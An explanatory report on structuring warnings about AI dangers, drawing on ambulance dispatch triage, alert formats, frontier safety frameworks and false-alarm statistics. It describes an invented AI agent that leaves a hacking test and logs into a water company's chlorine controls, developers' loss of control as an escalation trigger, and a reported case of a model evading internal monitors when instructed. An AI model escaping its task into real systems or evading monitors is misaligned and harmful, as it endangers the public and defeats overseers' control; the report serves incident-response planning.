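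> If criminals used a stolen employee login and a model like ours to attack one of your hospitals, we estimate a 40% to 70% chance that the model would gain administrator access. We cannot estimate how likely such an attack is. We have moderate confidence in this range. In our tests, the model completed 18 of 25 exercises on a simulated network, and the previous model completed 6. Two people read every transcript and found no cheating. The main gap is that nobody was defending the simulated network, so we do not know how often your staff would notice the model and stop it. One of our four testers would put the chance above 70%, because we allowed one attempt at each exercise and criminals can try again. We would lower the range if your security team caught the model in most runs on a monitored copy of your network. We would raise it if the model completed 22 or more exercises with five attempts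 at each. We will run the five-attempt test by 1 March and send you the result either way.

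## Assigning a response level

The hospitals' security director now has a mechanism, a list of assets, a window of dates and an estimate of 40% to 70%, but may still not know whether to call staff in on a Sunday or raise the matter at Thursday's meeting. A warning should therefore include a proposed response level, a category that specifies how fast the recipient should act and with what resources. Ambulance services routinely assign such levels, and researchers have measured how often they choose the wrong one.

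### How an ambulance dispatcher chooses a response

Many English-speaking countries use the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), in which dispatchers follow a computer script. A call goes through four steps.

1. The dispatcher asks scripted questions and picks the main complaint from a numbered list of 33. Chest pain is number 10 and a fall is number 17.
2. The answers lead to a letter for severity, from A (Alpha, the least severe) to E (Echo, the most).
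3. A last number, sometimes with another letter, adds detail. The code 10-C-3 means chest pain in someone aged 35 or over who is breathing normally.
4. The dispatcher sends whatever the ambulance service has already chosen for that code.

The standard response to 10-C-3 is one ambulance with an advanced crew, without lights and siren. If the patient is also clammy or has had a heart attack before, the code becomes a 10-D and the ambulance uses lights and siren. The code can also depend on time. *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* (Scott, Clawson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an 82-year-old woman who has fallen and may have broken a hip. Three codes could apply, depending on how long she has been on the floor.

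The dispatcher only has to describe the problem, because someone else has already decided, without a caller waiting, what to send. A service can also change its responses without rewriting the questions. Quebec, for instance, asks the MPDS questions but converts the codes to its own scale, from P0 for cardiac arrest to P7 for calls that may not need an ambulance.

### How well dispatch sorts calls

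*Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin et al., 2025) compared the codes for 96,099 ambulance calls around Quebec City with what paramedics found on arrival. It counted patients as urgent if the paramedics judged them unstable or potentially unstable. It also calculated how the standard MPDS levels would have performed on the same calls, treating C, D and E as urgent.

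| Measure | What it counts | Standard MPDS | Quebec's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Urgent patients whose call had an urgent level | 90.0% | 94.5% |
| Specificity | Stable patients whose call had a non-urgent level | 32.6% | 25.0% |
| Over-triage | Urgent-level calls where the patient was stable | 74.7% | 75.7% |
| Under-triage | Non-urgent-level calls where the patient was urgent | 7.2% | 5.4% |

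The under-triage figure of 7.2% is a share of the calls with a non-urgent level, not of urgent patients. The standard levels would have missed 10% of urgent patients, since their sensitivity was 90%.

Three-quarters of the urgent responses went to stable patients. Scott and colleagues, who work for the organisation that maintains MPDS, argue that much of this is deliberate. A dispatcher cannot examine a 50-year-old with chest pain over the telephone, so someone has to go, even if the heart turns out to be fine. They also object to grouping levels C, D and E, since a C call may get an ambulance without a siren.

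They have an interest in defending the system, but Quebec's figures partly support them. Paramedics judged 49% of patients urgent at P0, 33% at P1, 14% at P3, 6% at P4 and 5% at P7 (Quebec uses the missing levels mostly for transfers between hospitals). The levels put patients in roughly the right order, though about half were stable even at the top level. Nicoletta and colleagues had no hospital diagnoses to check the paramedics' judgments against.

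Results elsewhere vary. *The accuracy of medical dispatch* (Bohm and Kurland, 2018) reviewed 18 studies and rated the evidence from all but one low or very low. Dispatchers' sensitivity for cardiac arrest ranged from 66% to 93%. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* (Dami, Golay and colleagues, 2015) found 78% over-triage and 4.6% under-triage in a Swiss centre where dispatchers rely more on experience than on a script. According to the paper, American trauma surgeons have published acceptable rates for triage by crews at the scene (30–50% over-triage and 5–10% under-triage), but there are no agreed rates for dispatch.

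A response level is useful only if it changes the response. *Dispatch Decisions and Emergency Medical Services Response* (2025) examined patients with prolonged seizures, which are always an emergency. Fewer than half of them received the most urgent code. These mistakes did little damage because the ambulance response hardly differed between high and low codes, but that also means the codes were of little use.

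### Taking longer over less urgent calls

A trial in England tested whether dispatchers would sort calls better with more time. Ambulance services there had to reach many patients within eight minutes, and the clock started within about a minute of the call. Dispatchers often sent a vehicle before they knew what was wrong, and sometimes sent several, then recalled the ones they did not need.

In 2015, NHS England's Ambulance Response Programme began giving call handlers up to three minutes, later four, to find out what was wrong before the response-time clock started. Call handlers first asked a few questions to identify cardiac arrest and other immediate threats to life, and sent help to those calls at once. A University of Sheffield team evaluated the programme and found that services used their vehicles more efficiently. NHS England reported no safety incidents attributable to the change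 in more than 14 million calls, and in 2017 it extended the approach to the whole country.

This was not a randomised trial, and the figures include only safety incidents that someone noticed and reported, but the order of the questions is still worth copying. Someone who receives an AI warning can first ask, "Is the harm happening now, or could it start before we finish checking?" If the answer is no, they can leave everything else until later.

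### The first report from a major incident

One call is not enough to decide the response to a train crash or a bombing. UK emergency services use a format called METHANE, in which the first responder at the scene reports seven items in a fixed order. The order lets the control room anticipate each item and notice immediately if one is missing. The right-hand column applies the format to an invented incident in which an AI agent has left a hacking test and entered a water company's network.

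| Item | What the responder reports | First report to the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Major incident | Whether to declare one | Yes |
| Exact location | Where it is | The remote operator account at your northern treatment works |
| Type | What has happened | Our AI agent is logged in, and we do not know whether anyone directed it |
| Hazards | What could cause more harm | The account can change the chlorine dose |
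| Access | Safe routes in and out | Your duty engineer can disable the account; ours can read you the agent's logs by telephone |
| Number of casualties | How many, and how badly hurt | None known; the works supplies 60,000 people |
| Emergency services | Who is there and who is needed | Our security team is working on it; we need your duty engineer |

Responders send what they know before they can answer everything, then update it, so "ten casualties, number rising" is a good first report even if the final count is 43. A sender can report a control incident the same way, provided they timestamp each update and note what has changed.

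### Combining separate judgements

METHANE describes an incident but leaves the control room to decide how strongly to respond. The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), an international format for public warnings about storms, floods and other dangers, goes a little further. The sender rates three things separately:

- urgency, which can be immediate, expected (within about an hour), future or past
- severity, which can be extreme, severe, moderate or minor
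- certainty, which can be observed, likely (above about 50%), possible or unlikely.

The sender can also choose "unknown" for each, so there are 125 combinations. An authority can attach an action to some of them. In the United States, officials may send an "imminent threat" alert to mobile phones only for the eight combinations in which the danger is immediate or expected, extreme or severe, and observed or likely.

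CAP's lack of a confidence field is a drawback for AI warnings, because a well-supported estimate of 60% and a guess of 60% would both be labelled "likely".

Organisations with thousands of software flaws to fix face a similar problem. The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed and CISA adapted, is a decision tree. In CISA's version, an analyst answers four questions about a flaw: whether anyone is exploiting it, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control the attacker would gain, and how badly an attack would affect essential work and the public's well-being. Each set of answers leads to one of four outcomes.

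| Outcome | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Track | Fixes the flaw in its normal update cycle |
| Track* | Does the same, but watches closely for changes |
| Attend | Involves supervisors and fixes the flaw sooner than normal |
| Act | Involves senior leaders and fixes the flaw as soon as possible |

The alternative is to add up weighted scores, as the US government's cyber incident scoring system does. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, officials score each answer, multiply the score by a weight and add the results to get a number from 0 to 100, which sets a priority from "Baseline" to "Emergency". NCCIC's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a public example from the government centre that used the system, recommends that organisations change the options and values to suit their own needs.

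Adding scores lets a high mark in one category make up for a low mark in another. Suppose a scheme gives equal weight to severity, urgency and certainty, each out of 100. An unverified message that an agent controls the chlorine at a waterworks might get 100, 100 and 10, an average of 70. A confirmed leak of old, harmless test data might get 10, 100 and 100, which also averages 70. The water company should take a quick precaution and check the message, while the test data leak can be cleaned up the next morning. A responder who received only the score of 70 could not tell which response was needed.

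A tree would separate the two reports at the question about severity and lead to different actions. The responder could also see which answer led to each action and correct it. Scores are useful when there are too many reports at one level, since a team with 200 flaws marked "Attend" still has to decide which to handle first. A tree also grows quickly, since four questions with three answers each make 81 paths, and someone has to choose an action for each.

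### What exists for AI incidents

In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to set "clear indicators, criteria, and severity scoring" for control incidents and near-misses. They say severity may depend on what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems. Until the agencies set common scores, one developer may rate an incident "level 3" that another would rate "level 1".

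Researchers already rate AI incidents after the fact. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic, and a language model assigns the levels from reports of the incident. These ratings are useful for studying trends, but a responder needs a level before the harm is complete, when most types of harm would still be rated negligible.

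*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria, applied in order, that are meant to identify earlier which incidents need an international response. The assessor first checks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the incident is within scope. Three kinds of event then trigger escalation at once, before anyone has confirmed harm: AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control over its system. For everything else, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause, rates the harm, asks whether it could cross borders or be irreversible, and finally considers near-misses. The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard".

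The researchers applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. Other cases exposed four gaps, most of which also exist in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

- Many rules wait for confirmed harm. A developer may see someone steal its model's weights but never see what the thief does with them. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, warn that by the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to intervene.
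- Rules often treat each incident alone. X's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak, and no single image would have counted as a severe incident.
- Some thresholds are hard to test. A developer with an hour to decide cannot work out whether an event infringes fundamental rights under EU law. SB 53's figures (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) are clear but miss a breach that affects 10,000 people. The EU's rules for banks are more practical, with triggers such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.
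- Some harms never start or stop. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that asks whether harm is occurring would trigger every week. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a baseline and escalating when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud.

The test is weaker than the dispatch studies because it had no equivalent of the paramedics, so the researchers decided both what the rules produced and what they should have produced. They are also inconsistent about the Grok images and the psychological harm, counting both as escalated because the combined harm was severe enough, but reporting that neither reached the required level 4 in any category of their severity scale. An assessor who applied the scale strictly might not have escalated either case.

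One of the discarded cases shows that the response level depends on who receives the warning. OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities before the user carried out a school shooting. The case fails the criteria because AI did not cause the attack. That is a reasonable test for deciding whether governments should coordinate across borders, but the same information could have been urgent for the local police.

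### A decision table for AI warnings

A sender can propose a level by answering four questions about the warning.

- Mechanism: can the sender describe every step from the capability or event to the harm? If so, the path is complete, even if some steps are assumptions.
- Assets: would the harm be serious? The recipient should define this with things it can count. The hospitals might choose any injury to a patient, an emergency department closed for more than an hour, or the permanent loss of records.
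- Time: is there any usable warning time, or is it zero or less?
- Confidence: is it low, or at least moderate?

The answers lead to one of four levels. "Respond now" means starting the strongest response that can take effect in time, at any hour, and checking details along the way. "Contain" means taking a fast, easily reversed measure while someone checks the claim. "Plan" means giving one person the job and a deadline before harm becomes possible. "Watch" means handling the matter as part of normal work and reviewing it on a set date. The recipient reads the table from the top and stops at the first row that fits.

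| Mechanism | Assets | Usable warning time | Confidence | Response level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete path | Serious harm | None | Moderate or high | Respond now |
| Complete path | Serious harm | None | Low | Contain |
| Complete path | Limited harm | None | Moderate or high | Contain |
| Complete path | Serious harm | Some | Any | Plan |
| Incomplete path | Serious harm | Any | Any | Plan, starting with the missing steps |
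| Anything else | | | | Watch |

Three rules from the work on AI incidents should come before the table. First, reports with the same root cause count as one, so that small harms can add up. Second, any of Gomez and colleagues' three immediate triggers sets the level to "Respond now", and a developer might add its own capability thresholds to these triggers. Third, if the operator can no longer see what an agent is doing or stop it, the sender should assume that there is no usable warning time. This last rule adapts a proposal from Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) to judge incidents by observability and controllability.

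The table is enough to assign a level to the invented report to the water company. The agent is logged in to an account that can change the chlorine dose, so the path is complete. The harm could reach 60,000 people and start at any moment. The developer is highly confident because it has its own logs. The level is "Respond now", and the duty engineer should disable the account and have staff control the dose by hand.

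Suppose instead that the water company had received the same claim in an anonymous email. Only the confidence would be lower, so the level would drop to "Contain". The engineer could block all remote logins for a few hours and look through the access records. If the email was a hoax, the company would have lost little.

The hospital warning, by contrast, is at level "Plan". The path is complete, and turning ambulances away would count as serious harm. The hospitals have at least ten weeks of usable warning time, and the developer has moderate confidence. The director should put someone in charge of patching and set 15 March as the latest date to start.

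A four-month lag and late detection would leave no usable warning time, so the level would become "Respond now". The developer should write "Plan, but Respond now if criminals could have the model by April" and give its four answers next to the level. If the director knows that patching takes four weeks instead of 12, they can correct that answer and read off a new level.

The table has no column for likelihood because senders can rarely estimate it for the whole chain. When they can, the recipient should use the estimate to decide how much to spend within a level. Nobody has tested the table, and for some warnings the choice between "serious" and "limited" will change the level by two. Two people should apply the table separately before a warning goes out. If they disagree, they can compare their four answers to find the one that differs.

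### Where the comparison with dispatch fails

Dispatchers get feedback that people who warn about AI do not. The Quebec study included 19,487 urgent patients from one region over 15 months. With that many cases, officials can see which codes often assign the wrong priority and change them. In June 2023 they changed the priority of 126 codes, mostly upwards. Under-triage fell from 5.5% the year before to 4.7% that year, while over-triage rose from 75.1% to 77.7%.

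Severe AI incidents are rare and differ from one another. Gomez and colleagues say too few are on record to establish reliable baselines. Even if a table had given the right level for five severe incidents out of five, its long-run error rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). The next incident may also involve an ability that no model had when the table was written.

A paramedic also reaches the patient soon after the call and finds out whether the code was right. But if the hospitals patch their servers and no attack comes, nobody will know whether "Plan" was the correct level or the criminals were never interested. Criminals, unlike heart attacks, can also exploit the response protocol. A criminal who knows that low-confidence reports lead to blocked logins could send false ones to disrupt a hospital.

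For these reasons, an organisation should not treat its table as if its performance had been measured, as a dispatch code's has. It can get some practice by running near-misses and invented reports through the table, as Gomez and colleagues did with real incidents. The people who do this should not have written the table, and they should record the level they would choose before they look up the answer.

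## Agreeing on responses before the warning comes

A response level specifies how fast people should act. They may spend the first hours arguing about what "Respond now" involves and who can order it unless they have agreed on both beforehand. Ambulance services settle these questions before anyone calls. AI developers try to do the same in frontier safety frameworks, documents that state which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with such a document before the revisions of 2026.

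### From a finding to an action

To turn a test result into a decision, a framework needs five parts:

- a threat description, which explains who or what would cause the harm and how
- a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat calls for stronger safeguards
- a test that can show whether a model has reached the threshold
- a decision-maker who can delay or restrict the model
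- a required safeguard, with the step it must come before (further training, use inside the company, or release).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all five for hacking. The threat is that automation would allow far more attacks than human hackers can carry out. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can automate whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests would suggest that a model has reached the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and advises the company's top leadership, which decides. A High model needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release.

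Matching the test to the threshold is the hardest part to get right. The invented developer's model completed 18 of 25 exercises, but it started each one with an employee's login, and nobody was defending the network. One member of an advisory group could call that High, while another could object that the model had automated only the middle of an operation against an undefended network. OpenAI's group can settle such a dispute by ordering a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a trial by an outside organisation. This may take weeks, so a framework should specify what happens to the model in the meantime. The cautious rule is to treat the model as over the threshold until the deep dive is finished.

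### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) have the same purpose as OpenAI's document but arrange the parts differently.

| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Ability to help make known or novel chemical or biological weapons, to sabotage high-stakes work, or to automate AI research | "Critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation and AI research, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
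| What follows | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards that vary with the threshold, and a public Risk Report every three to six months | A response plan, usually with protection for the model's weights and safeguards before release |
| Who decides | Company leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation; a board committee oversees | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
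| Early alert | No separate level, but work on safeguards starts when a model seems likely to cross a threshold | None, though Anthropic thinks earlier thresholds for AI research may be sensible | An alert threshold before each critical level |
| Who outside is told | The public, at major releases; outside testers if OpenAI sees a need | The public, through redacted reports; outside reviewers in some cases; policymakers, about novel weapons | Governments, if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

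Suppose OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each find that a model they use only internally can break into many well-defended systems by itself. OpenAI's policy would require it to halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. Google DeepMind would have to protect the model's weights from theft, but would need safeguards against misuse only for external release. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so the finding would trigger no automatic response, although the company could still restrict the model, as it did with Mythos. A recipient who hears only that a model "crossed our threshold" can't tell what the developer has done about it, so the warning should name both the capability and the developer's response.

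Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are the best feature of the three documents for anyone who needs time to prepare. They are supposed to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. After an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to that level and draws up a response plan. But an alert set at 12 exercises would have given the invented developer no notice, because its models jumped from 6 to 18. To get any, it would have needed to test unfinished versions during training. Google DeepMind tests models at various stages and says it may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up.

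The company may also reset an alert that has gone off, provided the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level. That is reasonable when the test turns out to have been too easy, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the alert if the company announced each reset. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework, welcomes the revision overall but finds its governance section thin and its external accountability limited. The section is one paragraph and names no office or committee, so an employee with an alarming result could not learn from it whom to persuade.

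### From a test result to the release of Astra

The hardest case for OpenAI's framework came in August 2026, when several days of tests showed that Astra, a model still in development, had become much better at hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports the company's conclusion from the night before: "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

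| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI decided or announced |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out the Critical level. It pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security rules, expands monitoring and plans tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations |
| 18 August | It has paused some training for two weeks, its largest planned training run remains on hold, and it will revise the framework |
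| 28 August | It restarts the large training run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are good enough for release |
| 3 September | It releases Astra |

OpenAI gained 25 days by acting on "cannot rule out" instead of waiting for confirmation. Anthropic had been similarly cautious in February. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but found this increasingly hard to establish without subjective judgements, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway (Anthropic, 2026).

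The later evidence on Astra was much stronger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), experts saw the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks. In another test, it found and used two unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers, who could act on what they received. The 7 August announcement, however, included no product names and no date by which anyone outside should be ready, so it was at best a strategic warning.

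The framework's influence on what OpenAI did is less clear. The framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the company continued some work on Astra under the stricter rules. This may have complied with the framework, since OpenAI was introducing new controls and had not yet confirmed Astra's capability level. The two-week pause also followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for slowing down, so outsiders cannot tell how much the threshold alone would have achieved.

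In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But it announced the rewrite only after the finding, so the instructions for the most dangerous level were unfinished when the company needed them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported the rewrite.

The standard for safeguards was not public either. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other layers of protection, and its framework calls for it to set a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard. Its two September announcements do not give those levels, so readers cannot tell whether 91.5% was a comfortable pass or a narrow one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already objected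 that the sections on safeguards generally omit the level of assurance, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". That conclusion is slightly overstated, since OpenAI did delay Astra, but the objection to the missing standard still holds.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

A company can also rewrite a clear commitment. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

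Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if the most careful one stops and the others carry on, the least careful set the pace of development. The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

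The policy still contains commitments to delay, but they depend on competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
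| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can contain the risk | Delay as needed until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
| Competitors are close, and at least one has weak precautions | No commitment to delay, though it "would strongly consider" pausing |

The case against the change rests on the last row, a close race against a careless rival. A company would lose the most by pausing in that situation, and the models are probably also at their most dangerous. If every company reasons as Anthropic does, each can point to the others and none will stop, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did. A public promise to stop unilaterally gave rivals and governments at least one firm commitment to build an agreement around.

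Anthropic's argument is stronger if a pause would leave the world with the same models from less careful companies, and weaker if it would slow those companies too, for example by prompting a government to act. Nobody has tested which would happen. Some of the new commitments also need evidence about rivals that Anthropic may not have. Outside inspectors could help, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, check its safety practices and report incidents. But inspectors at Anthropic can reassure only its competitors, so Anthropic would need similar evidence from them.

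The other two companies have also kept some flexibility. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind takes other companies' models into account when it judges whether a release adds much risk.

Thresholds can also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and twice revised or clarified the threshold for automated AI research, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize". A warning that mentions a threshold should therefore give the policy's version and date. The recipient also should not count on the developer to delay a model's release. If the hospitals' security director postponed patching because they assumed a model over a threshold would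 be delayed, they could lose weeks they needed.

### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed that many companies share limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each one. The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

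The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words (strictly, word fragments) that actually come next, then:

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Pretraining loss, which researchers use more often, is the logarithm of perplexity.

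Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in support of the idea. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes a METR employee who prefers it to computing power as a measure because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and says a complete system for pacing AI development would have to mitigate them. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems, so a company could make a model more capable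 at that stage without changing its loss.

Some evidence suggests how much progress a perplexity cap would miss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a general index of ability still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a year under a perplexity cap would still allow about six months of normal progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining might put much more effort into later stages of training.

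The greater weakness for a responder is that perplexity doesn't show how an attack would work or which assets it would threaten. A developer could train two models from the same base, one to write legal summaries and one to attack networks. Both would have the same perplexity score, but only the second would give the hospitals a reason to patch their servers. A health ministry that learned of a record score could not tell whether to worry about viruses, hackers or neither.

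Perplexity could still help with timing. Researchers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and use it to forecast how strong the model will be. A large drop could therefore serve as an alert to start the specific tests sooner, just as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds start an assessment. The content of any warning would then come from the results of those tests.

### What to agree and rehearse

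Frontier safety frameworks mostly cover preventing harm and warning of it. Responding and recovering need more detailed plans, with named people and time limits. OpenAI introduced such a plan in August for training and testing its advanced models. It aims for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If an agent has probably broken a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

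OpenAI's rule is useful because it makes pausing the default when the team is uncertain, and the team can reverse a pause later. A team that has to prove danger before it stops anything will keep looking for proof while the agent continues. The drawbacks are some unnecessary pauses and the extra computing needed for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

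The plan also depends on the monitor raising an alert. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. A developer should therefore make sure that a report from an employee or an outsider can start the same 30-minute clock, and practise the plan at least once without an alert from the monitor.

Recipients need agreements of their own. The invented water company could settle these points before any agent enters its network.

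| Point to agree | The water company's answer |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer confirms that its agent is in an account that can change the chlorine dose |
| First action | Disable the account and control the dose by hand |
| If nobody has confirmed the report | Block remote logins while someone checks |
| Authority | The duty engineer, without a manager's approval |
| Backup | The shift leader, if the engineer does not answer within five minutes |
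| Time limit | 15 minutes from the first call |
| Return to normal | The head of operations, after someone has checked the logs and the water |

The company can then run a drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, with a harmless test account and messages that staff can recognise as an exercise. Suppose the engineer answers after four minutes, spends 25 minutes finding someone to approve the shutdown, and disables the account in one minute. The drill has taken 30 minutes, twice the limit, and faster software would have saved almost no time. The company needs to make sure the engineer knows that the agreement authorises them to disable the account, and that managers will support that decision even if the report turns out to be false.

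A drill should continue past the shutdown, because staff who can disable an account may never have dosed chlorine by hand for a whole shift. The hospitals should also restore a copy of their patient records from the offline backups and time it. If that takes three days, the director knows the backups will not keep the emergency department open on the first night. The director can then prepare paper records and agree with neighbouring hospitals where the ambulances will go.

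## Choosing when to warn, given false alarms

The water company's managers have agreed to support an engineer who disables an account because of a false report. They may have to do this often, because even a good test gives more false alarms than true ones when a danger is rare. A sender who waits until an alarm is probably true may never warn anyone.

### Why most alarms can be false

In this invented example, a government tests 10,000 AI systems, of which 1% are dangerous. Its test detects 90% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

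| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are true, or about 15%. The same calculation in probabilities is:

P(dangerous, given a flag) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there are 99 safe systems for every dangerous one. If 10% of the systems were dangerous, two-thirds of the same test's alarms would be true. Nobody knows what percentage of AI systems are dangerous, and it will change as models improve, so a tester should try several values.

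The test is still useful. A flag raises the probability of danger from 1% to 15%, and a result with no flag lowers it to about 0.1%. If a second test is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, a flag from both raises the probability to 77%. But if the same faulty software grades both tests, they may flag the same safe systems, and the second flag adds little evidence.

Long runs of false alarms are also normal. With these figures, there is a 43% chance that the first five alarms will all be false. The sixth still has a 15% chance of being true, but the recipient may have stopped reading the warnings by then.

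### When a 15% chance is enough

The cost-loss rule shows whether an alarm justifies a response. The response costs *C* whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real, the response prevents a loss of *L*. With a probability of harm *p*, responding is worthwhile when:

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

If a response costs 2 and would prevent a loss of 100, it is justified whenever the alarm has more than a 2% chance of being true. An alarm with a 15% chance easily passes that cutoff. Responding to all 585 alarms would cost 1,170 and prevent losses of 9,000, even though 495 of the responses would be unnecessary. Ambulance services accept similar odds. In Quebec, three-quarters of urgent responses went to stable patients.

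If the response costs 20, the cutoff rises to 20% and the same alarm no longer justifies responding. Responding to every alarm would cost 11,700 to prevent losses of 9,000. The recipient could instead order the second test and respond if it also gives an alarm, since the probability that the alarm is correct would then be 77%, well above the cutoff.

Recipients usually have several possible responses. For example, restricting logins might cost 2 and prevent a loss of 60, while disconnecting a server might cost 10 and prevent the full loss of 100. At a probability of 15%, both satisfy the rule, but restricting logins has the larger expected benefit (about 7, compared with 5). Disconnecting the server becomes the better choice above 20%, because it costs 8 more and prevents 40 more in losses.

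How strict the test should be also depends on how burdensome the response is. A stricter version might detect only 70% of dangerous systems but flag 1% of safe ones.

| | Original test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 585 | 169 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 15% | 41% |
| Dangerous systems missed | 10 | 30 |
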